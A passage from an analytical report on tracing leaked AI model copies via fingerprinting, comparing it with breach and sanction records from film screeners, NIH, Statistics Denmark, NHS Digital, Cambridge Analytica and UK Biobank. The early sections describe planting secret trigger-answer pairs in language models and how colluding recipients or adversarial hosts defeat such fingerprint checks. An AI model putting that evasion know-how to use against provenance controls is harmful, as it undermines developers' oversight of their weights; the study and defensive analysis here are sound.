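This method added 24,576 pairs without significantly lowering the model's average score on six standard tests. With 1,024 pairs, the model scored 61.1, compared with 55.8 when the pairs were English questions with random answers. Marking three other models of seven to nine billion weights, from Google, Mistral and Meta, lowered their performance by about 5%.

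Recipients often fine-tune a model for honest reasons, so a useful mark has to survive fine-tuning. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned the marked Llama on a public set of instructions, it still gave the secret answer for 77% of 1,024 pairs and for over 60% of 8,192. Although a smaller share survived when they added more pairs, the number of surviving pairs rose from about 790 to more than 4,900. In smaller models of one and three billion weights, roughly half of 8,192 pairs survived.

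Marking the model without the safeguards that protect its general performance made the marks more durable, with 97% of 1,024 pairs surviving, but lowered its test score from 61.1 to 58.0.

An unrelated model will sometimes give a secret answer by chance. Since the developer picks each answer at random from three candidates, another model should match it at most a third of the time. If a developer asks M questions and counts m matches, the chance that an unrelated model would do as well is at most

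exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

For 60 matches out of 100, the probability is less than one in a million, and a fine-tuned copy that kept 77% of its pairs would produce about 77 matches. This result shows only that the model descends from the developer's. Identifying the recipient takes a further step, and the developer has to ration its questions because Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a pair becomes public after one test and can't be used again.

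### Three colluders among 2,048 copies

To identify recipients, Nasery and colleagues use a common pool of pairs, each a question and a secret answer. They give each pair to each copy of the model at random with probability p = 0.243, so about a quarter of copies share any given pair. The developer then asks a suspect model every question in the pool. Whenever it gives the secret answer, every copy that was given that pair gets a point. The developer identifies the copy with the most points as the leaked one.

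They tested this with 2,048 copies and three colluders. Once the pool held more than 2,048 pairs, or about 500 per copy, the method named one of the colluders almost every time. A rough calculation shows why:

pairs that all three colluders hold: 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

of those, pairs that an innocent recipient holds: 29 × 0.243 ≈ 7

Each colluder scores 29 points and a typical innocent recipient scores 7. Some of the 2,045 innocent recipients will score higher by chance, but the highest score among them would probably be about 16.

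This calculation assumes that the colluders hide every pair they don't all share, but have to give the secret answer when all three of their copies agree. Nasery and colleagues also make the second assumption, but their worst case lets colluders reveal some of the other answers to throw suspicion on others. By the formulas in their proof, a colluder would then score about 39 and an innocent recipient about 14. Those formulas use a smaller p, so the figures are only a guide, and colluders who knew the real p could probably narrow the ratio further. Detection was still near-perfect in the tests against this kind of attack.

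The assumption that colluders must answer when their copies agree is the weaker one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against a company that runs a stolen model and tries to avoid recognition. Between 65% and 100% of checks failed, including every check on the pairs described here. The near-perfect figure therefore applies to recipients who pool their copies but don't otherwise interfere with the answers. A student who carelessly posts the file publicly would be easier to trace than a company that stole it.

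Larger coalitions are also a problem. With the same pool and the same p, four colluders would share about seven pairs and five would share fewer than two. The developer would need a pool of about 35,000 pairs, or about 8,400 per copy, to leave five colluders with 29 shared pairs. One model can hold that many, but fine-tuning would then erase a larger proportion of them. Nasery and colleagues prove that a big enough pool works against a coalition of any size, but their bound on the pool size is about 770 times larger for five colluders than for three.

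Nasery and colleagues don't expect large coalitions in practice, because consulting five models for every question costs five times as much as consulting one. That reasoning is fair for a commercial service but weaker for recipients who merge their copies into a single model, which *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes as cheap. A coalition may not need institutions to conspire with each other. If a developer issues a separate copy to each researcher, as Google does with AlphaFold 3, the professor and two students hold three copies, and a lab of five holds more than Nasery and colleagues tested.

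Their tracing rule always picks the copy with the highest score, so whenever it misses the colluders, the developer accuses an innocent recipient. It would pick a copy even if the suspect model were unrelated to all of them. A developer would need to fix this before punishing anyone. Requiring a minimum score, as Tardos's method does, would mean that in many of these cases the developer accuses no one.

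Nasery and colleagues did not test fine-tuning and collusion together. If fine-tuning removed 23% of the shared pairs at random, the three colluders would still score about 23 and a typical innocent recipient between five and six, which would be enough to tell them apart. But combining fine-tuning with collusion may well remove more pairs than the separate tests suggest.

### Smaller models and stricter accusations

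Researchers in federated learning have given more attention to false accusations, but they have mostly worked with small image classifiers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues first tested ordinary pairs against collusion. They gave 20 participants differently marked copies of an image classifier. Combining two copies barely reduced the classifier's accuracy but made the marks much less useful.

A combined model may give an answer that neither of the original copies would have given. This breaks the assumption behind fingerprinting codes, and the developer learns little from the answer. BlackCATT is meant to train the copies so that a combination still gives one of the colluders' answers. It sets the score needed for an accusation in advance, to cap the chance of accusing an innocent participant. The paper reports that the method works on several types of network and several sets of images. Previous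 attempts had succeeded only with very simple networks on handwritten digits.

Karim and colleagues report more detailed results in a preprint from September 2026. They imagined ten stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation, each with its own marked copy of a classifier, and repeated the test on a standard set of photographs. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent station in each investigation. The method correctly traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 combinations of two copies. It accused no one in the eight failures and never accused an innocent station.

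If the 880 investigations had been independent, finding no false accusations would put the true rate below about 0.34%, by the earlier rule of three. They weren't independent, because they came from only 16 trained systems. The 0.1% limit comes from a proof that assumes an innocent station's codeword is unrelated to the leaked model.

They tested two kinds of mark. One is embedded in the model's weights, and the developer reads the other from the model's internal responses to chosen inputs. The table shows how often each mark let the developer identify a colluder without accusing an innocent station, as more stations combined their copies. The first figure in each cell is for the navigation data and the second is for the photographs.

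| Copies combined | Mark in the weights | Mark in the internal responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| 8 | 15% / 0% | 76% / 100% |

When the coalition grew too large for the code, the method still accused no innocent station. An older code tested for comparison falsely accused someone in 50% of coalitions. This difference should matter more than a few extra detections to a developer that plans to ban a university based on a match.

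Marked copies were about 4.5 to 6 percentage points less accurate, which is a large loss for researchers who want to measure what a model can do. Two teams might also disagree about a result only because their copies carry different fingerprints. At least one attack erased both kinds of mark in all 20 runs.

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, train language models of seven to eight billion weights on 100 ordinary news texts. To test a suspect model, they check whether it assigns a higher probability to those exact texts than to slightly reworded versions, which would suggest that it has memorized them. The queries look like normal text, but the service has to reveal its probabilities as well as its answers.

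The test detected 97% to 100% of the texts in unmodified models. After fine-tuning, it detected 15% to 98%, depending on the model, the texts and the fine-tuning data. Four of the 24 results were below 20%. None of one rival scheme's marks survived any of the 12 fine-tuning tests that Xu and colleagues ran on it.

The test's threshold lets 5% of texts the model had never seen pass as memorized. This is the false-positive rate for a single text, not the rate at which the test would accuse an innocent company. With an unrelated model, about five of 100 texts should pass. If the texts behave independently, 15 or more would pass less than once in a thousand tries, so even the worst result is decent evidence that a model came from the owner.

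EverTracer watermarks every copy of a model with the same texts, so detecting the watermark in a leaked copy is not evidence of who leaked it. A developer could try training each recipient's copy on different texts, but Xu and colleagues did not test this or what happens when recipients combine their copies.

### A match names a copy

Suppose the professor's university received copy 17, someone unknown posts a model online, and its fingerprint matches copy 17 beyond reasonable doubt. The developer knows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. A student may have posted it, a thief may have broken into the university's server, or an administrator may have taken it from a backup.

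The developer itself may even have leaked the copy. Karim and colleagues point out that the server in their scheme holds every copy it issues, so a match can't show whether the server or the recipient was responsible for the leak. The server does have to commit to each recipient's codeword at the start, which prevents it from substituting another recipient's codeword after a leak. Like depositing a log's latest code with the university, this protects the record but doesn't show what happened to the file afterwards.

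The false-accusation rates in these studies count only cases in which the method identifies the wrong copy. Suppose that rate is one in 1,000 and one leak in five results from theft. Out of 1,000 matches, about one would point to a recipient whose copy never leaked, and about 200 would point to recipients whose copies were stolen. A code with an error rate of one in a million would spare about one of those 201 recipients. To spare the rest, the developer would have to investigate how the file got out.

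The developer can make this easier when it writes the agreement. If the university promises to keep the file secure and to report a theft within, say, two days, a match shows that something went wrong at the university unless the developer was the source. The developer could then hold the university responsible for poor security without proving who copied the file, and reserve the heavier penalty for deliberate leaks. A match alone would be a poor reason to expel a student. The university would need to check who had opened the file, which it can do only if it kept its own log.

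### Hollywood's marked screeners

Film studios have tried something like this in practice for more than 20 years. Before the Academy Awards, they send voters screeners, which are copies of the competing films to watch at home. In the 2003–04 season, Academy members had to sign a promise not to pass on their screeners, and studios marked individual copies to trace leaks. Research downloads have similar terms, with selected recipients, a signed agreement and a fingerprint.

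That winter several screeners appeared online, and the marks led investigators to the actor Carmine Caridi. He had been sending his screeners to an acquaintance in Illinois, Russell Sprague, who copied them. Caridi said he had taken no money and had thought Sprague was just a film enthusiast. The Academy expelled Caridi, the first expulsion in its history, and a federal court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000 over two films.

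Attribution and punishment both worked quickly. The mark identified Caridi's copies, but investigators still had to find out about Sprague. Warner Bros. also had copyright protection for its films, which an AI developer may lack for its model. US law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work without proof of loss.

A later match was less conclusive. When *The Hateful Eight* leaked in December 2015, investigators reportedly traced the file to a screener sent to the co-chief executive of a film company. He said he had never seen the disc, and someone in his office had apparently signed for it.

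Caridi's expulsion was very public, so it might have deterred other voters from leaking films. The technologist Andy Baio recorded each year which nominated films had leaked online and in what form. Most nominated films continued to leak each year, many of them from screeners. Screeners later accounted for a smaller share of leaks, but by then pirates could often get better copies from streaming services, so fear of being traced may not have caused the decline.

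These counts measure how many films leaked, not how many voters leaked them, so they are weak evidence against deterrence. Suppose 6,000 people receive a film and each leaks it with the same small probability. Half of all films would leak if that probability were only about one in 8,700. If the threat of expulsion halved that probability, 29% of films would still leak. One person like Caridi can also expose a whole season's films, so a threat that restrained every other voter would barely change Baio's figures.

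## Breach records of research-data schemes

The breach records of research-data schemes are more useful than Baio's film counts because the schemes' operators know whom they let in and record at least some of those people's breaches of the terms.

NIH shares restricted genetic and health data through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Approved researchers download the files and keep them on their institutions' machines. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations and 42,292 approved data requests up to July 2018. *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), also from NIH, describes each case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, covers the next six years in *Human Genomic Data* (2025).

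Researchers who use data from Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, work on its servers and may export only aggregated results, such as tables in which every cell covers at least three people or companies. The research service's annual report, *Årsrapport 2022*, lists how often the office has shut out an institution for a breach since 2014.

NHS Digital managed data for the English health service until NHS England absorbed it in 2023. It released patient data to universities, companies and health bodies, and audited some of them afterwards. In 2022 the BMJ, a medical journal, examined seven years of those audits. IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ* summarizes the findings.

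| Scheme and period | Access | Users or approvals | Breaches recorded | How found | What followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH dbGaP, 2007 to mid-2018 | Download | 42,292 approved requests | 38, of which recipients caused 18 | Self-reports and NIH's own checks; often not stated | 14 suspensions of one to six months | 0.09% of approvals; 0.04% for recipients' breaches |
| NIH genomic repositories, mid-2018 to May 2024 | Mostly download | No matching total | 40 | Progress reviews, self-reports, whistleblowers | Penalties in eight cases; nine still open in September 2024 | – |
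| NHS Digital, about 2015 to 2022 | Download | No matching total | Hundreds | Audits | No organisation lost access | – |
| Statistics Denmark, 2022 | Hosted | 528 institutions | 1 | Output checks | One institution shut out | 0.2% of institutions |
| Statistics Denmark, 2023 | Hosted | 528 institutions at the start of the year | 5 | Mostly output checks | Five closures of an institution, each for a month | Up to 0.9% of institutions |

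The table leaves out the UK's accredited-researcher and secure-lab services and the US federal research data centres, so Denmark is its only example of a secure research centre. The rates can't be ranked against each other because an approved request and an institution are very different units.

### What people did wrong

NIH's rate of about 0.1% includes mistakes by NIH itself and by the scientists who supplied the data, so it is not the share of researchers who misbehaved. Such mistakes account for 20 of the 38 violations, by a count of the case descriptions. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In another, an investigator submitted data on 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing.

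That leaves 18 breaches by recipients, or about one for every 2,350 approvals. The rate per person must be higher, because one investigator can hold many approvals. By 2014 only 2,221 investigators had received data from dbGaP. If, for illustration, the 42,292 approvals had gone to 4,000 people, 18 breaches would be a rate of 0.45% per person.

| What the recipient did | Cases | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
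| Research outside the approved project | 7 | 7, for three or six months |
| Shared, stored or moved data against the rules | 6 | 4, for one to six months |
| Published or presented results too early | 4 | 3, each for six months |
| Kept data on a system with a security weakness | 1 | None |

Most of these breaches are mundane misconduct of the kind the professor's team might commit. One researcher uploaded restricted data to a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another emailed unencrypted datasets to colleagues who were all approved to have them. A third changed jobs and downloaded the data again at the new university without reapplying. None of the 18 descriptions mentions a sale or an attempt to identify a participant.

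GAO found a similar mix after 2018. Of the 40 violations, seven involved research outside the approved request, seven involved security breaches such as compromised servers, and three involved unapproved people getting the data. Another ten were papers that didn't cite the NIH database, an omission GAO doesn't regard as a data management or security violation.

Danish breaches are narrower and consist mainly of sending home microdata, or rows about individual people or companies. Many of these breaches are probably accidents. Statistics Denmark counts even a column of pseudonymous identity numbers as microdata, and it warns researchers that the log files their programs produce may list a few rows.

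The English audits found organisations, including Imperial College London and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, handling patient data outside the terms of their agreements. In one case, according to IET, local health commissioners let the company Virgin Care have sensitive, identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission.

It is less clear how many organisations broke the terms. IET writes of hundreds of organisations, while the BMJ's headline refers to hundreds of breaches, as does Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022). These counts can differ because one audit can find several breaches. medConfidential, a patient privacy campaign group, points to an audit of the data company Harvey Walsh that found what appeared to be at least four breaches of data protection law. "Hundreds" is also too vague to use in calculating a breach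 rate.

### Breaches turn up where someone looks

NHS Digital sent auditors to the organisations that held its data, while NIH mostly relied on its recipients to report problems. This difference may explain why NIH's recipients appear to behave far better than NHS Digital's.

NIH's terms require researchers and their institutions to report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it. NIH committees also review researchers' annual and end-of-project reports. GAO found that NIH identified the later violations through these reviews, self-reports and whistleblowers, but did not proactively audit whether recipients had specific security measures in place, such as encryption. GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations that researchers don't report, and recommended that it start monitoring compliance.

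The earlier cases fit that diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 breaches by recipients involved research outside the approved project or results released too early. Both tend to show up in papers, talks and progress reports, which NIH or a rival scientist may read, whereas a student who copied a dataset for a friend would leave no such record.

NIH recorded about three and a half violations a year before mid-2018 and about seven a year afterwards. Requests seem to have grown much faster. In the 2023 financial year alone, NIH's restricted repositories received about 47,200 requests and approved roughly 37,000 (around 78%). That is close to the total for dbGaP's first eleven years, although the newer figure covers more repositories and may count renewals differently. The rate of recorded violations has therefore probably fallen well below 0.1%. Researchers may have become more careful, or the committees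 may be catching a smaller share of violations.

Statistics Denmark faced the same ambiguity when its recorded breaches fell from 11 in 2021 to one in 2022, a year in which researchers sent home about 250,000 files. Because the number was so low, it reorganised its output checks and retrained the people who did them. In the first quarter of 2023, they found four breaches.

If the office had been equally likely to find a breach in any of those 15 months, the chance of at least four of the five falling in the last three months would have been less than 1%. So the checks had probably been missing breaches in 2022, and the 0.2% in the table is too low. This is the clearest case in these records of a count that rose because the host looked harder.

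Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport 1. kvartal 2023* reports that an institution lost access for a month after each of the four breaches. The next three quarterly reports, *Kvartalsrapport 2. kvartal 2023*, *Kvartalsrapport 3. kvartal 2023* and *Kvartalsrapport 4. kvartal 2023*, record one more breach and then none. The closures may have deterred users, or the new security test, which requires users to answer ten random questions correctly, may have taught them the rules.

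A clean quarter is easier to interpret if the host also publishes how much it checked. In early 2024 the office inspected nearly 20,000 files, about 40% of those that researchers took out, and found no microdata (Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport 1. kvartal 2024*). Suppose six of the roughly 50,000 files had contained some. A random 40% check would have missed all six with probability

0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

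So the result is good evidence that there were fewer than six, provided the checkers can recognise microdata. The checks may not have been random, though, since most of the inspected files were images. Even so, this is a much stronger statement than NIH can make about its downloads. An AI developer could publish the same two numbers for files leaving a hosted model.

### What happened to those who were caught

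NIH recorded 18 recipients as breaking the terms and suspended 14 of them for an average of four months, after which each could apply again. For a download scheme, that is a fairly reliable sanction once NIH knows about the breach.

The length of the suspensions doesn't closely match the risk to participants. A researcher who posted information about participants on a public website lost access for three months. The three who published or presented results during an embargo, a period reserved for the scientists who collected the data, each lost access for six months, though NIH says such breaches have no effect on the protection of participants. It may have imposed the longer suspensions to encourage data sharing, since scientists who fear being scooped have less reason to share. After one of these breaches, NIH also published an editorial in the same journal about the importance of embargoes,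 which comes close to the public disapproval that Nagin describes.

Self-reporting didn't visibly reduce penalties in the earlier period. A researcher who reported their own unapproved research was suspended for three months, the same as four others whose case descriptions mention no self-report. NIH later became more lenient. GAO found that NIH often imposed no penalty on people who identified a violation themselves and quickly corrected it. This helps explain why only eight of the 40 later cases led to penalties, some of which may have been only a plan to fix the problem.

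In England, sanctions for breaches largely disappeared. According to IET's account of the BMJ investigation, none of the organisations that broke their agreements lost access. medConfidential says that no audited recipient has received a lasting sanction since 2016, and that in some cases no follow-up was published. It blames the absence of the legal backing promised in 2014. Harvey Walsh had already been found in breach in September 2016, before the audit that identified the four apparent breaches of the law.

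In *Data sharing audits*, NHS England says it can suspend access, have data destroyed or report a recipient to the privacy regulator, but that it weighs any penalty against possible harm to patient care. This is a sensible reason for restraint when the recipient uses the data to plan hospital services, but a weaker one when the recipient is a drug company. It hardly seems to justify never withdrawing access from anyone.

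The merger with NHS England added a conflict of interest. Commenting on the BMJ's findings, Philip Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, said an organisation with "so many roles and motivations" could never protect patient data as well as an independent body. The health department replied that NHS England would take over the same obligations (Medical Xpress). NHS England has continued to list audits, with entries up to 2026.

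The English record at least shows that detecting breaches isn't enough to make a sanction likely. If hundreds of audited breaches led to no loss of access, the sanction factor for loss of access in the expected-penalty formula was close to zero, however good the auditors were. Recipients may still have feared bad publicity, because NHS Digital published its audits.

### Downloads against hosted data

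The Danish and NIH breach rates are not a reliable measure of whether hosting data is riskier than letting researchers download it. Denmark's hosted service had five breaches in 2023, equal to about 0.14% of the 3,665 people who had actively used it the year before. NIH, which allows downloads, recorded 18 breaches by recipients, equal to 0.04% of approvals. The Danish rate is roughly three times NIH's, but it is measured against users rather than approvals.

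The two schemes count different acts as breaches. The Danish office records a breach when a researcher sends home a file with a few rows of personal data. An NIH researcher is allowed to move the same rows from one approved folder to another, because the whole dataset is already on the university's machines. The Danish researcher also has to send the file through a system that logs it, and someone may inspect it, while NIH has no comparable view of what its researchers move.

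The schemes also differ in how bad a breach can get. The Danish office can usually identify which file left and who sent it. Where users download the data, the compromised servers in GAO's list may have held entire datasets, and it can be hard to establish what an intruder took.

NIH's case descriptions contain some encouraging evidence for a developer that has to recall a faulty model. After one participant withdrew from a study, NIH asked 49 approved users to destroy their copies and any results based on them, and it confirmed that they had. It did the same with 64 users who had received the data on the 77 people. But these recipients had broken no rule and could download a corrected version, so they had little reason to keep the old one. Recalling valuable weights from someone who had decided to keep them would be much harder. NIH's descriptions also don't explain how it confirmed the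 destruction.

NIH funds both kinds of access, so it could in principle provide a better comparison. Researchers who use data from its All of Us programme, which aims to recruit at least a million Americans, must analyse it on a cloud platform. The programme carries out random audits, and the platform automatically flags large data transfers and unauthorised access from abroad. However, GAO breaks down the 40 violations by type, not by repository, so readers can't tell whether All of Us had fewer.

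### Suspending a person or a whole institution

For years Denmark had one of the harshest sanctions of any research scheme. If a researcher sent home microdata, Statistics Denmark closed access for everyone at the institution that owned the project, even if the researcher was visiting from elsewhere. The institution then had to explain the breach and submit a plan to prevent another. Danish guidance for researchers, *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater*, justifies punishing the institution on the ground that a serious breach suggests it has not taken its responsibility seriously enough.

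Statistics Denmark tightened its rules in 2014, and at first glance this seems to have worked. It recorded 24 breaches that year, then 19, 20 and 17 in the next three. From 2018 to 2021 it recorded 9, 5, 7 and 11. The average fell from 20 a year to 8, even though researchers were sending home more files, from 110,000 in 2015 to more than twice as many in 2022.

The timing of the decline points at least as much to prevention as to the harsh rule. The rule was in force throughout, but the count fell only slowly in the first four years of the series. The larger drop came after the office introduced a new system in 2017 that restricted the types of file researchers could send home. The office also ran data security seminars every year from 2016 to 2019. It gives no figures for the years before 2014, so the series starts too late to show whether the threat of closure had an immediate effect. In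 light of the events of 2022, some of the earlier decline may also reflect weaker checks.

Closure didn't stop every institution from offending again. The 11 closures of 2021 affected only nine research environments, so at least one was closed more than once that year. A university with hundreds of users can easily have another careless one, so a repeat closure is less damning than it may seem.

The office has since softened the rule. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, a first minor breach closes only the project and the responsible person's access, until the office has accepted the institution's report. Repeated minor breaches within two years lead to suspensions of one month and then three months, and the institution can lose its agreement. A first severe breach, such as a deliberate attempt to identify someone, leads to a three-month suspension. Reporting a breach counts in the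 user's favour, and the office ignores earlier breaches more than two years old.

Even under the softer rule, the office won't accept statements of intent in the institution's report. The institution has to state, for example, who met to discuss the breach, when, and what they decided. The suspension lasts at least until the report is good enough, which gives a university an immediate reason to fix its training or its defaults.

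NIH mostly suspends individuals. It depends on recipients to report breaches, and suspending whole institutions would give them a reason not to. Statistics Denmark inspects exported files itself, so an institution can't hide a breach in those files by not reporting it. Institution-wide sanctions are therefore safer on a hosted system, whether the host is a statistics office or an AI developer. The exception is misuse the host can't see, such as a researcher copying figures from the screen by hand.

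These records don't isolate the deterrent effect of sanctions. NIH's recipients are mostly geneticists, while Denmark also admits ministries, consultancies and interest groups, and NHS Digital supplied organisations that run health services. The schemes also differ in their data and in what they count as a breach. Most importantly, each scheme chose how severely to punish breaches and how hard to look for them. A host that cares about compliance will probably do more of both, and may therefore record more breaches.

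A better test would keep the users and the checks the same and change only the sanction. Denmark came close to this in 2024, when a new sanctions policy took effect. But certification also became compulsory for all users that year, so any change in breaches would have been hard to attribute to the sanctions. Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2024* (2025) mentions the new policy and reports 545 institutions and just over 4,000 certified users, but gives no figure for breaches.

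## Two investigated breaches: Cambridge Analytica and UK Biobank

Annual totals give little detail about individual breaches, but investigators have published enough about two of them to trace the data from people who had permission to use it to people who didn't. In 2014 an academic collected Facebook users' data with the company's permission, then passed it to a political consultancy without authorization. In April 2026 sellers on a Chinese website offered health data that UK Biobank had made available to approved hospitals.

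### Kogan's survey app

Aleksandr Kogan was a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Facebook had already given his laboratory aggregate figures on friendships around the world for a study he published with two Facebook employees. In 2014 his private company, Global Science Research, agreed to collect data on American voters for SCL Elections, a British firm whose affiliate Cambridge Analytica worked on US political campaigns.

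Kogan's company paid people a few dollars each to take a personality survey and log in through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends without asking the friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have shared data on up to 87 million people. His company predicted people's personality traits from the pages they had liked and sent the results to SCL.

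Facebook's terms prohibited app developers from selling users' data or passing it on. These terms were weaker than a typical research agreement, because any developer could accept them with a click and Kogan's university wasn't a party to them.

Facebook missed a good chance to prevent the breach. It tightened its rules in the spring of 2014, and when Kogan applied for wider access under the new rules, its reviewers quickly refused because his app didn't need the data. But existing apps could keep operating under the old rules for about another year, so the refusal didn't end the access his app already had.

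Facebook also failed to detect the transfer. It could see what the app requested from its servers, but not what Kogan did with his copy. By its own account, it learned of the transfer from a Guardian article in December 2015. Attribution was easy because the article named Kogan.

### Certificates of deletion

Facebook removed the app and demanded that everyone who had received the data delete it. In June 2016, Kogan certified that he had deleted it, as part of a confidential settlement. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who had also received data, signed a certificate that summer. SCL's chief executive, Alexander Nix, didn't sign one until April 2017, 16 months after the Guardian's article.

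Facebook didn't inspect anyone's computers. In March 2018 it suspended Kogan, Wylie and the companies from its platform. The next day the New York Times and the Observer reported that copies of the data still existed, and the Times said it had seen some of the raw profiles. Facebook then hired forensic auditors. They were already at Cambridge Analytica's London office when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked them to leave to keep them from interfering with its investigation. Facebook had waited about 21 months to check Kogan's certificate, although it could have made an inspection a condition of their settlement.

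The ICO later questioned whether the certificates were accurate, because parts of the data seemed to have reached other people and systems. Even an honest signatory could have been wrong, because Kogan could delete his own files but couldn't know what everyone who had received a copy had done with theirs.

### What each party paid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, acted against Kogan, Nix, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook. The ICO acted against Facebook and SCL.

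| Party | Main finding or allegation | Formal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kogan | FTC: the app falsely told users it would not collect identifying information | No fine; an order to delete the data and anything derived from it, and not to mislead people about how he handles personal data |
| Nix | FTC: he took part in the same deception | The same order, without a fine |
| SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica | FTC: Cambridge Analytica deceived users; ICO: SCL ignored an order to answer an American's request for his data | £15,000 fine for SCL; FTC order without a fine for Cambridge Analytica |
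| Facebook | FTC: it broke a 2012 privacy order; ICO: it failed to protect users' data | $5 billion in the US; £500,000 in the UK |

Kogan, the researcher, paid no fine, while Facebook, which had given him access, paid $5 billion. The main reason is that the FTC generally can't fine someone for a first deception but can fine a company for breaking an earlier order, and Facebook had been under one since 2012. The $5 billion also covered privacy failures unrelated to Kogan. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most it could impose under the law in force at the time, and Facebook eventually paid without admitting liability.

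The FTC brought its case against Kogan over what his app had told its users, not over his broken promise to Facebook. A developer whose model leaks may not be able to bring a regulator a similar case, because a researcher who passes on the weights hasn't necessarily deceived the public.

Facebook could have penalized Kogan itself much earlier. It removed his app in 2015, but its settlement with him was confidential, so he avoided most of the informal punishment that Nagin describes until the scandal broke in 2018. That publicity probably hurt him more than the FTC's order did.

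Kogan told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that he didn't accept that he had broken Facebook's policy, arguing that a policy has to be enforced to be real. The argument was convenient for him, but it also fits what Becker's model predicts when people expect no penalty.

The penalties imposed on Facebook gave it a strong reason to restrict access, and it sharply reduced the data available to outside apps, including those run by honest researchers. Fining the host can therefore reduce breaches without making researchers any more afraid of committing one.

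### How data left UK Biobank's platform

UK Biobank had vetted its researchers and had contracts with their institutions, so it started from a stronger position than Facebook. The fullest account of its breach is the June 2026 report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which consisted of three trustees and two outside members of another UK Biobank committee. An independent risk expert assisted them.

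Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download its data. It then required most researchers to work on its hosted platform. It marked its own data files as non-downloadable but still let researchers download files they had created, since they needed to publish their results.

A researcher could therefore alter a table of participants' records, save it as a research result and download it. UK Biobank's rules prohibited this and its training covered the rules, but nobody inspected files before researchers downloaded them. The committee believes that the people behind the three listings used this method.

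UK Biobank knew about the gap and had been working on an automated output check since 2025, partly because NHS England wouldn't release family doctors' records to the platform without one. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a secure research environment "seemingly without output checking". The listings came to light the following month.

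### An anonymous email

On 14 April 2026 UK Biobank received an email from an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, who said that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

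UK Biobank was already paying a firm to monitor the internet and the dark web, but none of its controls had picked up the listings. The committee's risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email. Yet its staff found two of the three listings by searching the site, and Alibaba now uses a keyword search to remove new ones. A similar search before April might have found them, though someone would have had to read dozens of irrelevant listings.

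Monitoring inside the platform didn't help either. The company that runs it reports suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, only afterwards, and the committee doesn't mention any such report about these exports. UK Biobank later obtained backup audit logs going back to mid-2024 and began reviewing them, but warned that they might be incomplete. The host therefore had some record of what had happened but didn't use it to discover the breach.

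### Tracing a few rows to a project

Attribution started well because UK Biobank gives each participant a different identifier in every approved project, according to one of its procurement documents. A participant who is number 1482093 in one project might be 5310764 in another. Anyone with the master list can therefore identify the project from a screenshot of a few rows.

Suppose the identifiers are seven-digit numbers, of which there are nine million, and each project uses 500,000 of them. A random seven-digit number has about a 5.6% chance of appearing on a given project's list. The chance that ten independent random numbers would all appear there is

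0.056¹⁰ ≈ 3 in 10 trillion

Even with 4,000 projects to check, the chance of a false match would be about one in a billion. Tracing data this way is far simpler than marking a model, because the identifiers are part of the data and don't affect its quality. But they are also easy to remove. If a seller deleted or renumbered that column, UK Biobank could still recognize its data but might not be able to tell which project it came from.

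By 17 April, three days after the email, UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions. One approach was to pose as a buyer and ask the seller for samples.

| Listing | What UK Biobank traced | Explanation from the lead researcher | Consequence by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | An unregistered postgraduate used a registered colleague's login | UK Biobank banned the hospital |
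| 2 | A screenshot to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital; the dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | The Beijing lead researcher said the dataset didn't come from the Beijing project | UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its collaborator, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and wrote to the Shanghai hospital |
| 3 | A data extract to a project at Tongji Hospital | An unregistered temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account | UK Biobank banned the hospital |

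UK Biobank traced the first and third cases to a project and an institution, but depended on the lead researcher to name a person. Both lead researchers blamed someone junior who wasn't on the project. This may well be true, since sharing passwords is common, but it is also the least damaging explanation for everyone on the project. The committee acknowledges that its account relies heavily on what the institutions said and that it had little opportunity to check this independently.

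The audit logs might help test these explanations by showing, for instance, when an account exported the file and whether it had logged in from an unusual address. They would be less helpful in showing whether the colleague had lent the password, lost it or done the export themselves.

The identifiers don't show that the data came from the platform. The Xiangya project had downloaded data in earlier years, and that copy would presumably contain the same project identifiers. An output check can't stop someone from selling an old download, so the committee's statement that a breach like this one "should no longer be possible" with a check in place is true only of exports from the platform.

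### A ban despite a second match

UK Biobank traced identifiers in the listing's screenshot to the Beijing hospital's project. The project's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and reported that it wasn't the one the project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and found that it had supplied that dataset to the Shanghai project, which involved different institutions.

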